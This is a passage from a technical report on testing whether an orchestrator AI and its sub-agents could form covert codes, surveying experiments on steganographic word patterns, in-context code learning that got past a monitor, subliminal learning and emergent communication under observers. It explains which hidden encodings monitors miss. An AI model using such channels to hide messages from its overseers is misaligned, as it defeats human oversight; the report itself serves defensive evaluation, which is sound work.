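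The evidence on model size is contradictory. Deng and colleagues found that prompts made for a small model did about as well or better on a larger one, while prompts made for a large model did much worse on a smaller one. Melamed and colleagues found the opposite in the Pythia family, a set of models that differ only in size. Testing a smaller related model is therefore a poor substitute for testing the receiver. It is also unclear whether a quirk of Kimi's small sub-agents would have persisted when Moonshot replaced them with larger ones partway through training.

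### Why odd text is not yet a hidden code

Anyone who read a log of these prompts would see that something was wrong, and a program could detect it too. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied garbled prompts in 17 open models of up to about 3 billion parameters and in one small model they had trained on children's stories. A search generated the prompts while the models stayed fixed. Where the researchers could check the training data, the garbled prompts relied on rarer tokens than ordinary prompts do. A simple classifier could also tell the two kinds apart with high accuracy from a handful of the model's *activations*, the numbers the model calculates internally as it reads. The classifier acted as an observer with access to the receiver's internals, which a person reading the log does not have.

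The garbled prompts also lack private information. In Deng and colleagues' classification tasks, the same prompt accompanied every review, so it could not give the receiver information about any particular review.

A hidden code requires the receiver to respond in surprising ways to messages that look ordinary, and these responses seem to be weaker than those to strange-looking messages. In a second task, rewriting sentences in a different tone, Deng and colleagues restricted the policy to fluent prompts, and the score for preserving the sentence's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. With no prompt it was 37.4, so fluent prompts kept part of the effect, although some of what remained may be due to their plain meaning. Melamed and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural text to their search. The resulting prompts did worse than the unpenalized ones in 70% of comparisons but better than GPT-4's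 reconstructions in 81%. They contained fewer strange tokens, but that is a weaker standard than passing for normal writing.

When Melamed and colleagues removed one token at a time from a prompt, the token whose removal changed the model's output most was often a punctuation mark, in natural prompts as well as garbled ones. They measured changes in the output as a whole, not in whether an answer was right. Punctuation is still worth testing, because few reviewers would question a missing full stop.

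To run the test, the developer writes an instruction and several variants that a reviewer would accept as equivalent, each changing one feature, such as tone, word order or punctuation. The developer sends every version to the receiver many times, always with an empty context, and compares the receiver's choices. Repeating an identical message shows how much those choices vary by chance.

Small effects take many runs to detect. If one version leads the receiver to a given choice 40% of the time and another 60%, a test with about 95 runs of each will detect the difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If the figures are 45% and 55%, the test needs about 390 runs of each. With two equally likely states, codes built on these differences would have decoded accuracies of 0.60 and 0.55, respectively. As with the ceiling, the developer should use fresh runs to retest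 any version that stands out.

### Skill at reading a hidden pattern

Some codes require the receiver to do more than react to tone. The information may be spread through a message as a pattern, which the receiver has to extract and decode. Models differ greatly in how well they do this.

Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, asked Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude-Haiku-4.5 to hide short phrases in answers to everyday requests. They trained neither the senders nor the receivers. They told both sides in the prompts that a message was present and which encoding rule applied, but the rule often didn't specify how the encoding should appear in the text. In 158 of the answers, the phrase could be read from a pattern in the word lengths. When all three models tried to decode these answers, Gemini recovered 157 of the phrases,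 GPT 19 and Claude 1.

The word-length pattern was poorly hidden. A monitor that saw only the request and the answer scored each text for suspicion. Among answers written by Gemini, it rated a text with the pattern as more suspicious than an innocent one in about 98% of comparisons. For another pattern, in the first letters of words, the figure was 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini recovered 158 of 162 phrases hidden in first letters, and the other two models recovered one each. The first-letter pattern is much closer to a hidden code because one receiver reads it almost perfectly and a monitor finds it hard to spot.

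The weaker readers could have failed at finding the symbols in the text or at turning them into a phrase. All three models decoded nearly everything when the encoded string appeared openly in the text, which suggests that the second step was not the main problem. To separate the steps, Tailor and colleagues took 72 texts by Gemini, 12 for each of six kinds of pattern, and gave the other two models different amounts of help.

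| Task | Claude-Haiku-4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the phrase with the original instructions | 5 of 72 | 16 of 72 |
| Recover it when told how to extract the symbols | 57 of 72 | 30 of 72 |
| Extract the symbols exactly | 31 of 72 | 29 of 72 |
| Rebuild the phrase from the model's own symbols | 25 of 72 | 29 of 72 |
| Rebuild it from the correct symbols | 56 of 72 | 72 of 72 |

The first two rows ignore spacing and capital letters, while the others require an exact match. Claude's main difficulty was evidently not knowing what to look for, since it gained 52 phrases with instructions and lost none. GPT had more trouble carrying out the extraction. It gained 22 phrases and lost eight that it had recovered without help, but it never failed when it had the correct symbols. The instructions also told the models where each pattern began and ended, which the researchers had worked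 out using the hidden phrase, so a description of the method alone would probably help less.

The jump from 5 to 57 suggests that it is risky to rely on a receiver not knowing the method. An orchestrator writes its sub-agents' instructions, so it could in principle explain the method itself. An observer could then look for that explanation in the log, unless the method reached the receiver some other way, such as in a document it had to read. A sub-agent that can run programs could also use one to extract the symbols, so the developer should test it with the same tools it will have in use.

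A receiver can recover a hidden phrase without reading every character correctly. Tailor and colleagues edited texts so that the hidden phrase changed by one character, and Gemini still returned the old phrase in 44 of 58 cases and the new one in only 4. When they replaced the whole phrase, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. It may have read most of the pattern and then corrected the result to a sensible phrase, since many of the one-character changes produced misspellings. Such correction works for English phrases but not for arbitrary numbers, which an orchestrator may have to pass on. A developer's test should therefore hide arbitrary values as well as phrases.

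These scores come from models that were told to decode a hidden message. A sub-agent that can decode on request may not respond to the same pattern when it is only told to write a program. Running the test again without mentioning a hidden message would show whether the sub-agent's work changes with the hidden value. The three models also come from their companies' cheaper ranges, and a current flagship model may decode more.

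### Kinship with the sender

Gemini had written 153 of the 158 texts with the word-length pattern, so it was mostly reading its own work, which may have contributed to its lead. Where a rule was open to interpretation, Gemini may have interpreted it the same way when reading as when writing. The comparison cannot separate this advantage from general ability.

Whether the sender and receiver were related made little difference when the text followed the rule literally. Of 45 such messages written by Claude, GPT recovered 43 and Claude recovered 41. Of 27 written by GPT, Claude recovered 26 and GPT recovered all 27. These results fit the idea that being related helps mainly when the sender and receiver have to fill in something the rule doesn't specify, and an emergent code has no stated rule.

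The best-known evidence that a shared starting model matters comes from *subliminal learning*, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a student model on the rest. When the student started from the same model as the teacher, it picked up the preference for owls. GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. When the two started from different models, the effect generally disappeared.

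In that experiment, only the receiver changed. Cloud, Le and colleagues proved that if a teacher and a student share a starting point, a small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, or at least not away from them. This result doesn't apply to a frozen receiver, because its weights are not updated. The same team also put the number sequences into a model's context instead of training on them, and the trait did not carry over. Subliminal learning is therefore only indirect evidence about frozen receivers, but the in-context test, which is the closest to that case, is reassuring.

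A frozen receiver could still share associations with a related sender. In the weather-sentence experiment by Dineen and colleagues, a fresh receiver decoded every value when the sender's code followed an order that models already favored. Kimi's orchestrator and sub-agents may share many such associations because they have a common origin.

A developer can estimate how many responses the sender and receiver have in common before training. Each model separately pairs a set of private values with a set of ordinary phrases, and the developer counts how often the pairings agree. With four values and four phrases, random pairing gives one agreement on average and complete agreement once in 24 tries. Repeating the test with a model from another company shows whether the agreement arises because the sender and receiver are related or because most language models share the same associations, which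 also matters when choosing a sentinel. Garbled prompts have worked across model families, which suggests that an unrelated receiver will still share some responses with the sender.

### The order of the checks

The checks are most useful in an order that starts with the assumption behind all the others.

1. **Memory.** The developer sends the same test message to a new receiver and to one that has already done many jobs. If their choices differ by more than chance, something is carrying over, perhaps saved notes or shared files. The remaining checks then describe only the receiver's first job.

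2. **Ordinary wording.** If equivalent versions of an instruction lead to different choices, the developer can calculate the ceiling for a code that uses them and knows which features to watch once training starts. If no version has an effect, a code would need wording that the developer did not try, which training may still find.

3. **Garbled text.** A strong response here calls for a filter on the sender's messages that rejects improbable text. If the receiver responds to garbled text but not to ordinary rewording, such a filter may remove most of what the sender could exploit.

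4. **Reading patterns.** A receiver that reads hidden patterns without help could act on one from the first message, and a less capable reader may be a safer choice if it can still do the job. If it succeeds only with instructions, the developer should look for anything in its input or tools that could supply them. Failure even with instructions makes a code of this kind unlikely, but the receiver may still react to tone or punctuation.

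5. **Kinship.** If the receiver shares associations with the sender that an unrelated model lacks, changing to a receiver from another family should remove them. If the unrelated model shares them too, the change will achieve little. In either case a new receiver has to go through all the checks again, since responses do not carry over from one model to another in any predictable way.

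## Checking whether the receiver learns a code from past messages

A receiver with fixed weights may still learn a code in context if it keeps earlier messages and finds out which jobs succeeded. Language models can learn from a bare record of success and failure, though not under all conditions. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), a Llama model that saw rewards for its past answers went from 3% to 58% accuracy at classifying bank customers' questions. With the simplest way of presenting the record, its accuracy stayed at about 2%. The experiment had no sender or observer, so it did not test whether a model can learn a covert code this way.

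### A code from one bit of feedback

Dineen and colleagues tested whether two language models could use this ability to build a code. They trained neither model, so the experiment includes the fixed receiver this report covers but not the trained sender.

In the simpler of the two games, which has no monitor, the sender sees one of four private values and chooses one of four sentences, all accurate summaries of the same public inspection report. The receiver sees the sentence and guesses the value. Both then learn whether the guess was right, but the receiver never sees the value, even after a wrong guess, and the sender never sees the guess. Nobody gives them a code, the sentences appear in a new random order each round, and the sender's instructions forbid it to disclose the value.

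Each of nine pairings played 15 games of 24 rounds, followed by new test cases without feedback. Six pairings scored above the 25% expected from guessing. The best pairing, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, scored 95%.

In the harder game, the sender writes its own messages. It works for a security company and knows which of four network connections is malicious. The receiver works for a customer and must choose one connection to block. The sender is instructed to summarize a public report in one sentence and to keep the finding confidential. A monitor, also Sol, reads the report and the proposed sentence, and blocks the sentence if it appears to disclose or encode the finding. The sender sees which connection the receiver blocked.

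After 60 rounds, Sol pairs in ten games picked the right connection 98.8% of the time, and the monitor had passed every final message. When the researchers gave the same messages to a receiver without its history, accuracy fell to 26.2%. Some messages differed in little more than the order of a few ordinary words.

Some messages made claims that the report didn't support, and four spelled out the answer with initial letters. Excluding these left 228 messages, written by Sol and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The receiver got 220 of them right with its history and 63 without it.

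The set-up made a code easier to form. Any change in wording stood out because the public report stayed the same for all 60 rounds, whereas an orchestrator's instructions vary much more from job to job. Both models also knew that the team scored when the receiver blocked the malicious connection.

### What the controls show

Dineen and colleagues tested whether the receiver relied on the wording by swapping messages. In Sol's security games, they replaced the sender's message with one the sender had written for a different finding, and the receiver followed the replacement in all 160 tested decisions. They repeated the test in the sentence game, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as sender and Sol as receiver. When the swap changed the sentence, the receiver's answer matched the replacement's value 74% of the time and the true value 8% of the time.

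One experiment tested the role of feedback by continuing 20 Sol games from round eight, when accuracy was 54%, both with and without feedback. Final accuracy was 87.5% with feedback and 58% without it. The pairs kept exchanging messages in both versions, so messages without outcomes taught the receiver very little. When Sonnet sent to Sol without any scores from the start, accuracy was exactly 25%, compared with 65% with scores.

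This seems to conflict with a finding by Kwon, Koh and colleagues (*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, 2026) that flipping, randomizing or removing the rewards in a model's context hardly changed how much the model improved. They tested six models on four benchmarks, with no sender or observer. The tasks probably explain the difference. On an ordinary benchmark, a model may have a fair idea of what a good answer looks like before it sees any score. In the sentence game, the link between sentence and value is arbitrary and the receiver never sees the value, so the score is its only evidence of that link.

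Sol pairs scored 95% when both models kept their histories, but 25% when the researchers cleared the receiver's throughout and 39% when they cleared the sender's. Without its history, the sender was mostly inconsistent. For three of the four values, it tended to pick the sentence whose position in the list matched the value, and the list changed every round. A trained sender shouldn't have this problem, because its habits are in its weights. Wiping the orchestrator's memory is therefore unlikely to lower the score as clearing the sender's history did here.

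A very simple program, used in place of the receiver, decoded 61% of Sonnet's final messages, compared with 65% for Sol. It assigned each sentence the guess that feedback had most often confirmed. An observer with the receiver's guesses and scores could run the same program. The monitor in the security game had neither, because it saw each message on its own.

The receiver's early failure to decode messages is also a poor guide to what they contain. The researchers mapped sentences to values using Sonnet's final messages, then used that mapping to decode messages from round four. This was about 10 points more accurate than the receiver had been at the time, so the messages already contained information that the receiver was missing.

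A developer can run similar controls on a working system:

1. Take recent messages and give them to the receiver with its saved history, then to a fresh copy. A difference shows that the history matters, but it may only mean that the receiver has learned about the project.
2. Swap in messages that the sender wrote when its private information was different. If the receiver's choices follow the swapped message only when it has its history, and the messages don't state the information openly, it has probably learned a code.
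3. Measure what the receiver could achieve without knowing the code, rather than assuming that this equals guessing. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), which adjusted the models' prompts and left their weights alone, a receiver could rule out some answers just by noticing which parts of a message repeated. The researchers measured that advantage and used it as their baseline.

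### Pairs that failed

Sol was the receiver in all the security games, but Dineen and colleagues tried five different senders, with ten games each.

| Sender | Correct with receiver's history | Correct without it | Messages delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 26.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 26.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 30.0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 20.6% | 94.4% |
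| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 30.6% | 10% |

Luna's messages nearly always got through, but the receiver learned nothing from them. The format checks or the monitor rejected nine in ten of Sonnet's final messages, and each rejection counted as a failure, so Sonnet's score is far below guessing. Opus succeeded in three games out of ten. In one of those it used a pattern of initial letters, and the receiver could read 13 of 16 messages without any history, so that code depended more on the receiver's skill at reading patterns than on learning.

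In the sentence game, Sol read Sonnet's messages well, but when Sol sent and Sonnet received, accuracy stayed at 25% and Sonnet gave the same guess in every final test. Two pairings with Opus as receiver produced no usable result because Opus's calls failed in every test.

For a developer who plans to train the sender, the receiver's failure is more reassuring than the senders' failures. Luna's wording may not have been consistently linked to the finding, and training on a reward could create that link. But training the sender can't exploit a receiver that gives the same answer whatever it reads. Still, Sonnet failed on one task with one set of instructions, and a different prompt might have produced a different result.

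Even Sol did not always form a code. In an earlier study that also forbade disclosure, only 2 of 20 Sol pairs did so by the researchers' criterion. In another, which let the sender hint at the value through its wording, all seven pairs did. The two studies also differed in the public report, the monitor and what the sender learned after each round, so the ban on disclosure may not explain the different results. All ten Sol pairs formed a code in the later security game, which also forbade disclosure. Small changes in set-up evidently have large effects, so a single negative test is weak evidence about a system that differs in any of these ways.

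### Agreement before the first message

The receiver doesn't need to learn some codes because both models already expect them, as in the weather-sentence test by Dineen and colleagues. This is their closest condition to a trained sender because the sender keeps the same habits whatever happens during the game. However, the researchers chose those habits rather than training them with a reward.

They repeated the test with sentences on other subjects, again without a monitor. For each subject, they compared a mapping that Sol favored when asked in advance with one that conflicted with its expectations. A Sol receiver played eight games with each mapping.

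| Subject of the sentences | Familiar mapping, before play | Conflicting mapping, before play | Familiar, average to round 4 | Conflicting, average to round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 100% | 0% | 96% | 34% |
| Times of day | 97% | 0% | 100% | 26% |
| Compass directions | 59% | 19% | 57% | 48% |
| Inspection results | 25% | 31% | 48% | 49% |

A mapping that followed the familiar order of weather or times of day helped the receiver immediately, while one that conflicted with that order misled it completely. Feedback corrected the weather mismatch by round eight. The choice of mapping made no difference for the inspection sentences, which have no natural order.

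In the compass experiment, the researchers asked senders and receivers separately to pair directions with values. Their pairings matched every time, yet the receiver started the game at only 59%. Testing for shared expectations by asking two models to pair values with phrases, as in the kinship check, can therefore overstate how well one will interpret the other's messages in use.

Shared expectations also work with far more messages than trial and error does. With 64 sentences in a natural order, the receiver decoded 94% before play, while guessing would get less than 2% right. When the researchers shifted the order by half the list, the receiver started at zero and reached only 3% after 24 rounds. In another test, Sol wrote its own descriptions of weather and time of day to represent 16 values, without a list or example. A fresh receiver recovered 59% of the values.

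A reward would normally steer a trained sender toward the mapping already familiar to the receiver, because that mapping earns reward from the first message, while a conflicting mapping earns none until the receiver has learned it.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of agreement more widely in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. They asked more than 20 models to choose from lists of options, sometimes to match a partner they could not communicate with. The study involved no training, messages or observer. The models often coordinated as well as people or better. Models from the same family agreed more, which supports treating kinship as a risk. More reasoning did not clearly improve coordination.

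The models' failures are also relevant because the models sometimes favored different answers than people would. When asked to coordinate on one of five prizes, people chose money so often that two of them picked at random would match about 87% of the time. The figure for the models was 54%, and they chose chocolate most often. Many models picked 1979 from a list of years because it was the only prime number, which few people would notice. Conventions like these would suit a hidden code, since two models could arrive at them independently without a human reader noticing anything unusual.

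### How long learning takes

Where no expectation helps, a receiver can still learn by elimination. Suppose there are four states and the sender always uses the same sentence for each. Whenever a sentence appears, the receiver guesses a state that it hasn't yet ruled out for that sentence. The right state is equally likely to be its first, second, third or fourth guess, so the average number of appearances up to the first success is

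(1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5

If each sentence appears in a quarter of the rounds, that takes about 2.5 × 4 = 10 rounds. With *K* states and *K* equally common sentences, the average is *K*(*K* + 1)/2 rounds, or 136 for 16 states and 2,080 for 64.

The 10 rounds are an average for one sentence, and some sentences take longer. The formula that Dineen and colleagues derive for this strategy gives the receiver an expected accuracy of 71% after eight rounds and 93% after 16. The receiver can learn faster if it knows that each state has only one sentence, because once it confirms a state for one sentence, it can rule that state out for the others. Dineen and colleagues calculate that a receiver that makes full use of this reaches 97% after eight rounds.

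The Sol pairs were slower, at 54% after eight rounds, probably because the sender was still changing its choices while the receiver was learning them. An orchestrator that has finished training would no longer change its code, so a receiver might learn it faster than in these tests.

Receivers can also learn a code faster than elimination would allow. With 16 sentences in the shifted order, elimination would give an accuracy of about 16% after 24 rounds. The receivers averaged 69%, although the four games varied widely. They had presumably detected that the whole list had shifted and applied this to sentences they had seen only once or twice. A developer who relies on a code being too large to learn has to consider whether it has a pattern.

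### Choices for the system's designer

The surest way to stop a receiver from learning a code is to clear its context after every job. Shortening its memory is much less effective. With only the latest eight rounds, Dineen and colleagues' receiver still decoded 95.6% of Sol's final messages, and 16 rounds worked as well as all 60. In eight random rounds, each of four findings has a 90% chance of appearing at least once, so even a short history is close to a complete set of worked examples. But the researchers shortened the memory only after the code had formed, so we don't know whether one would have formed with an eight-round memory from the start.

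Private notes can make up for a short memory. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.4-mini invent a code for eight objects over 200 rounds. Both copies had fixed weights, were openly told to build a code, and saw the right answer after each round. Nobody observed them. With 25 possible messages, pairs that remembered only the last 20 rounds reached 75% accuracy, and pairs that could also keep a private notebook reached 87%. With 64 possible messages, accuracy without notebooks was 52% whether the pair remembered 20 rounds or 40, while a pair with notebooks reached 94% with a memory of only ten rounds. Each memory length had a single run, so the exact figures mean little. But limiting a sub-agent's context may do little to stop it from learning a code if it can write notes to itself.

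Shared records are also worth checking. In one version of the game, the program running it compiled a table of which messages had worked and showed it to both models. With 27 possible messages, accuracy late in the game was 83%, compared with 66% for pairs with only the 20-round memory. An ordinary log of successful instructions could serve the same purpose if sub-agents can read it.

A shorter memory can help agents agree. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) put 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks where each had three neighbors. When two neighbors met, each tried to choose the same letter as the other. In decentralized networks, agents that remembered two encounters matched 99.6% of the time by the end, while those that remembered ten matched 85%, because longer memories preserved outdated choices. The agents had no secret to pass on and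 no observer, and their weights didn't change, so the study bears only on how conventions form. Still, it is a reason not to assume that reducing memory always makes a system safer.

If the receiver never finds out whether a job succeeded, it has little to learn an arbitrary code from. The orchestrator can still receive its training reward, since the receiver doesn't need to see it. However, withholding feedback did not erase what Sol pairs had learned in their first eight rounds, and it does not prevent codes that rest on shared expectations.

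Outcomes are also hard to hide in practice. A sub-agent that writes software may see whether its tests pass, and it can infer from a request to redo a job that its last attempt wasn't good enough. The developer therefore has to check everything the receiver reads, including the orchestrator's next instruction, for signs of success or failure.

In Dineen and colleagues' games, each pair developed its own code. A receiver given the history of a different Sonnet-to-Sol game scored 33%, not much above guessing, so changing partners would have disrupted most of these codes.

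Copies of a trained orchestrator have the same weights and probably the same habits, so what a sub-agent learns from one copy could help it read the others. Rotating the sub-agents does little to prevent this learning if they share notes or inherit each other's histories. Switching to an orchestrator from a separate training run is more likely to disrupt a learned code, though both orchestrators could have learned the same familiar mapping.

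Working together for a long time does not by itself produce a private language. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents describe abstract shapes to each other, again without training or an observer. The pairs succeeded in 95% of rounds. Human pairs shortened their descriptions over time and came to share labels, but the agents kept writing long descriptions. About 98% of the agents' turns contained shared vocabulary, and the figure was the same when the researchers paired descriptions from agents that had never interacted. These agents had nothing to hide and could describe each shape as fully as they liked, whereas the models in the security game could score reliably only by conveying something they were not allowed to state.

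## Running small experiments in which agents invent codes

A developer doesn't need a large model or a real task to study how codes arise. Researchers in *emergent communication*, the study of signals that learning agents develop for themselves, often use a *referential game*, in which one agent has to tell another which of several objects it means. They usually call the agents the speaker and the listener, which correspond to the sender and the receiver in this report.

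*Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) describes a typical round. A program picks a target object, such as a car, and shows it to the sender. The sender composes a message from symbols that mean nothing at the start. The receiver sees the message and a set of candidates, which includes the target and several *distractors*, and chooses one. If it chooses the target, both agents earn the same reward, and training makes the sender's message and the receiver's choice more likely in similar rounds.

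The game is an easy first test to run because a program can score it without understanding the messages. With nine distractors, a receiver that ignores the message is right 10% of the time, so reliably higher accuracy shows that the messages carry information. The agents can be small networks, and the developer controls exactly what each one sees. In some versions, the sender sees the distractors as well as the target and can write just enough to rule them out (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). An orchestrator that knows which options its sub-agent is choosing between is in a similar position.

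The basic game is a form of Lewis's signaling game (*ReferentialGym*, 2020), so the players have the same goal. Because nobody else is listening, they have no reason to hide anything.

### Codes that ignore what a picture shows

In 2016 Jakob Foerster and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to invent communication protocols for cooperative tasks. The next year, Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni trained pairs of networks in which one used a single symbol to tell the other which of two photographs to pick. In these experiments the senders and receivers both learned, and no observer monitored their messages.

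The symbols that agents invent need not stand for things like dogs or boats. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) studied the same kind of game and found that the two agents' internal representations of the images matched each other almost perfectly but did not capture what the images depicted. Agents trained on photographs could even communicate about blobs of random noise. Listing the objects in the pictures would not have revealed the code, even though the reward did not encourage concealment.

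*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) gives theoretical support for this result by showing that agents can play the game optimally even if the images that share a message have nothing in common. For example, suppose there are 100 symbols and each image gets one at random. The target and a single distractor share a symbol 1% of the time, and the receiver then has to guess. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 99.5%.

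A frozen receiver with no memory could not use such a code, because it could not learn which symbol goes with which image. The noise result also came from agents that had adapted to each other. But the test is useful with any receiver. If a trained sender and a frozen receiver still succeed on inputs that have lost their meaning, the messages must convey something other than that meaning.

### An adversary that reads the messages

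Yu, Mu and Goodman (2022) added an adversarial observer to the game in *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games*. The sender had to describe the target so that the receiver could identify it, without leaking information to the observer. The sender and receiver both learned, so neither was fixed.

The agents developed covert signals when they had either additional training time or shared knowledge that the adversary lacked. After training against the adversary, they also used fewer messages, each with more meanings.

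It makes sense that shared knowledge would lead to ambiguous messages. Suppose there are two equally likely targets and two messages, and a coin toss that only the sender and receiver can see decides which message stands for which target. The receiver always identifies the target correctly. The adversary sees each message equally often for both targets, so it is right half the time, even if it knows how the coin toss assigns the messages.

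In this example, the available accuracy *V* is 0.5 when calculated from the messages alone, while the decoded accuracy *J* is 1. The rule that *V* is never lower than *J* assumes that the receiver has only the message. If the receiver also has private context, such as a history of earlier jobs, the developer has to calculate *V* separately for each version of that context and average the results, which gives 1 here.

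Both of Yu and colleagues' conditions can hold when the receiver is frozen. A sender training against an unchanging monitor can keep trying to get around it for as long as the developer continues training, and a receiver from the sender's model family may share associations that the monitor lacks. However, the receiver in their game could learn during training to use what it shared with the sender, while a frozen receiver must already be able to do so or learn how in context.

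Adding an adversary doesn't always make messages more obscure. Bernard, Mickus and Takamura (2024), in *The Emergence of High-Level Semantics in a Signaling Game*, found that an adversarial agent pushed the messages in an image game toward high-level concepts. The sender and receiver learned together, and the adversary was meant to supply a useful training signal. An adversary's effect presumably depends on what it does and how its success affects the reward.

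### Competing interests and missing symbols

An orchestrator and a sub-agent may not have exactly the same goals, for example if the sub-agent's earlier training makes it less likely to help with what the orchestrator is trying to do. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) measured how a conflict of interest affects communication when both agents are learning and no one is monitoring them.

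In their game, the sender's target is an angle on a circle, and the receiver's target is another angle a fixed distance away. The sender sees its own target and sends one symbol, and the receiver, which sees neither target, answers with an angle. Each agent's loss is the angle between the answer and its own target. The same answer is best for both agents when the targets coincide, but when the targets are 180° apart, any change in the answer that lowers one agent's loss raises the other's. If the receiver guesses at random, each agent's average loss is 90°.

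The networks had two hidden layers, and each run lasted 480,000 rounds. The researchers tried gaps from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°. Communication weakened as the gap grew and became negligible at 120°.

In a second version, the messages were numbers rather than symbols. At gaps of 120° and 150°, the receiver worked out its own target almost exactly, while the sender's loss was usually close to the gap. At 120°, the two losses add up to about 120°, far below the 180° expected from guessing, so communication would appear successful if measured by total loss. But the sender does worse than if the receiver had guessed. Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that this is not communication in the usual sense, because only one side benefits.

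Freezing the receiver gives the sender an advantage. Suppose the receiver answers each message with a fixed angle, and its answers cover the circle. The sender can then choose the message whose answer is closest to its own target, so its loss is near zero whatever the gap between its target and the receiver's. The receiver's loss equals that gap, but it can't learn to ignore the messages, so a conflict of interest gives much less protection than it would if the receiver could learn.

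Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, tested what happens when parts of a message go missing. The sender described an image in ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20. Each symbol had a fixed chance of being replaced by a blank before it reached the receiver, and the sender never found out which ones. Both agents learned from the outcome of the game, and there was no observer.

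The agents responded by building redundancy into their messages, so that the receiver could identify the image from only part of a message. If half the symbols go missing, a fact that depends on one symbol gets through 50% of the time, but a fact repeated in three symbols gets through 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time. Codes that developed under noise also worked at other noise levels, including no noise.

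A trained sender could also learn to repeat itself in this way for a frozen receiver, provided the receiver already responds to more than one version of the cue. Disrupting messages during training may therefore produce a more robust code than disrupting them only afterwards.

### Models that already know a language

The agents described so far started without a language. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) gave the game to models that can already read text and interpret images. They changed only the prompts, without training the models.

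The sender saw ten images and invented a vocabulary for describing them. It was instructed to make the descriptions clear to the receiver but opaque to an overseer, the observer in this study. The receiver either got the sender's vocabulary or invented its own from the same images. The overseer saw the images and the message but did not know the sender was using a special language. The table gives the accuracy over 300 rounds with GPT-4o as the sender. Guessing would score 10%.

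| Model reading the message | Images | Receiver with sender's vocabulary | Receiver with its own vocabulary | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Flags | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | Photographs | 97% | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | Geometric scenes | 85% | 56% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL | Flags | 94% | 43% | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL | Photographs | 85% | 15% | 13% |
| Qwen2-VL | Geometric scenes | 70% | 20% | 18% |

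Without the sender's vocabulary, GPT-4o understood another copy of GPT-4o much better than Qwen did. No weights changed, so this result applies to a frozen receiver more directly than results from jointly trained agents do. It is also another reason to check whether the sender and receiver are related models. The receiver's lead over the overseer is harder to interpret because the receiver, unlike the overseer, knew that the language was invented. A third model, Pixtral, read its own covert messages well, but its scores in plain language were close to guessing, so its results are hard to interpret.

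These messages were opaque but not hidden, since many consisted of invented syllables or strings of letters and digits that anyone reading a log would notice. GPT-4o, acting as an uninformed overseer, still identified about half of the flags and photographs. Fifteen people who tried the covert flag descriptions were right 31% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A human reviewer may therefore underestimate how much a model can learn from a strange message.

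### How reward changes what words mean

A pretrained model can also turn ordinary words into a private code. Researchers use the term *language drift* for a gradual departure from human language. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) describes this drift as the benign version of the private conventions that colluding agents might use.

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) connected two pretrained translation models, one that translated French into English and another that translated that English into German. They rewarded the first model according to the probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, given the first model's English. The second model also kept learning, so neither side was fixed. There was no observer, but the researchers compared the English with human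 translations.

They tried two remedies. One added a language model's estimate of how probable the English was, which rewards fluency:

*R* = log *P*(German|English) + *β* log *P*(English)

The other, called *grounding*, rewarded English that matched a picture of the scene. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The language model in these runs was trained on Wikipedia articles.

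| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Reward and grounding | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Reward and fluency | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Reward, fluency and grounding | 23.7 | 27.9 |

With the reward alone, the German improved but the English got much worse. One model began using "punk" to mean "child", and did so in 15 of 35 sentences where the human translation had "child", although nothing in its training data linked the two words.

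Lee and colleagues found that the fluency term restored most of the English score but preserved grammar better than meaning, and some word swaps remained. For an observer, this could be worse than broken English, because a fluent sentence with a changed meaning attracts less suspicion. When they used both remedies, they saw no such swaps, and the quality of the German was highest. For an orchestrator, the equivalent of grounding would be to check each instruction against the known facts of the job.

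Agents can give a private meaning even to true, fluent sentences. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), a sender described one of two similar cartoon scenes to a receiver. In one experiment, the sender could only choose among captions that people had written for that scene, so every message was fluent and accurate. The receiver learned alongside the sender, and people tested the messages by taking the receiver's place.

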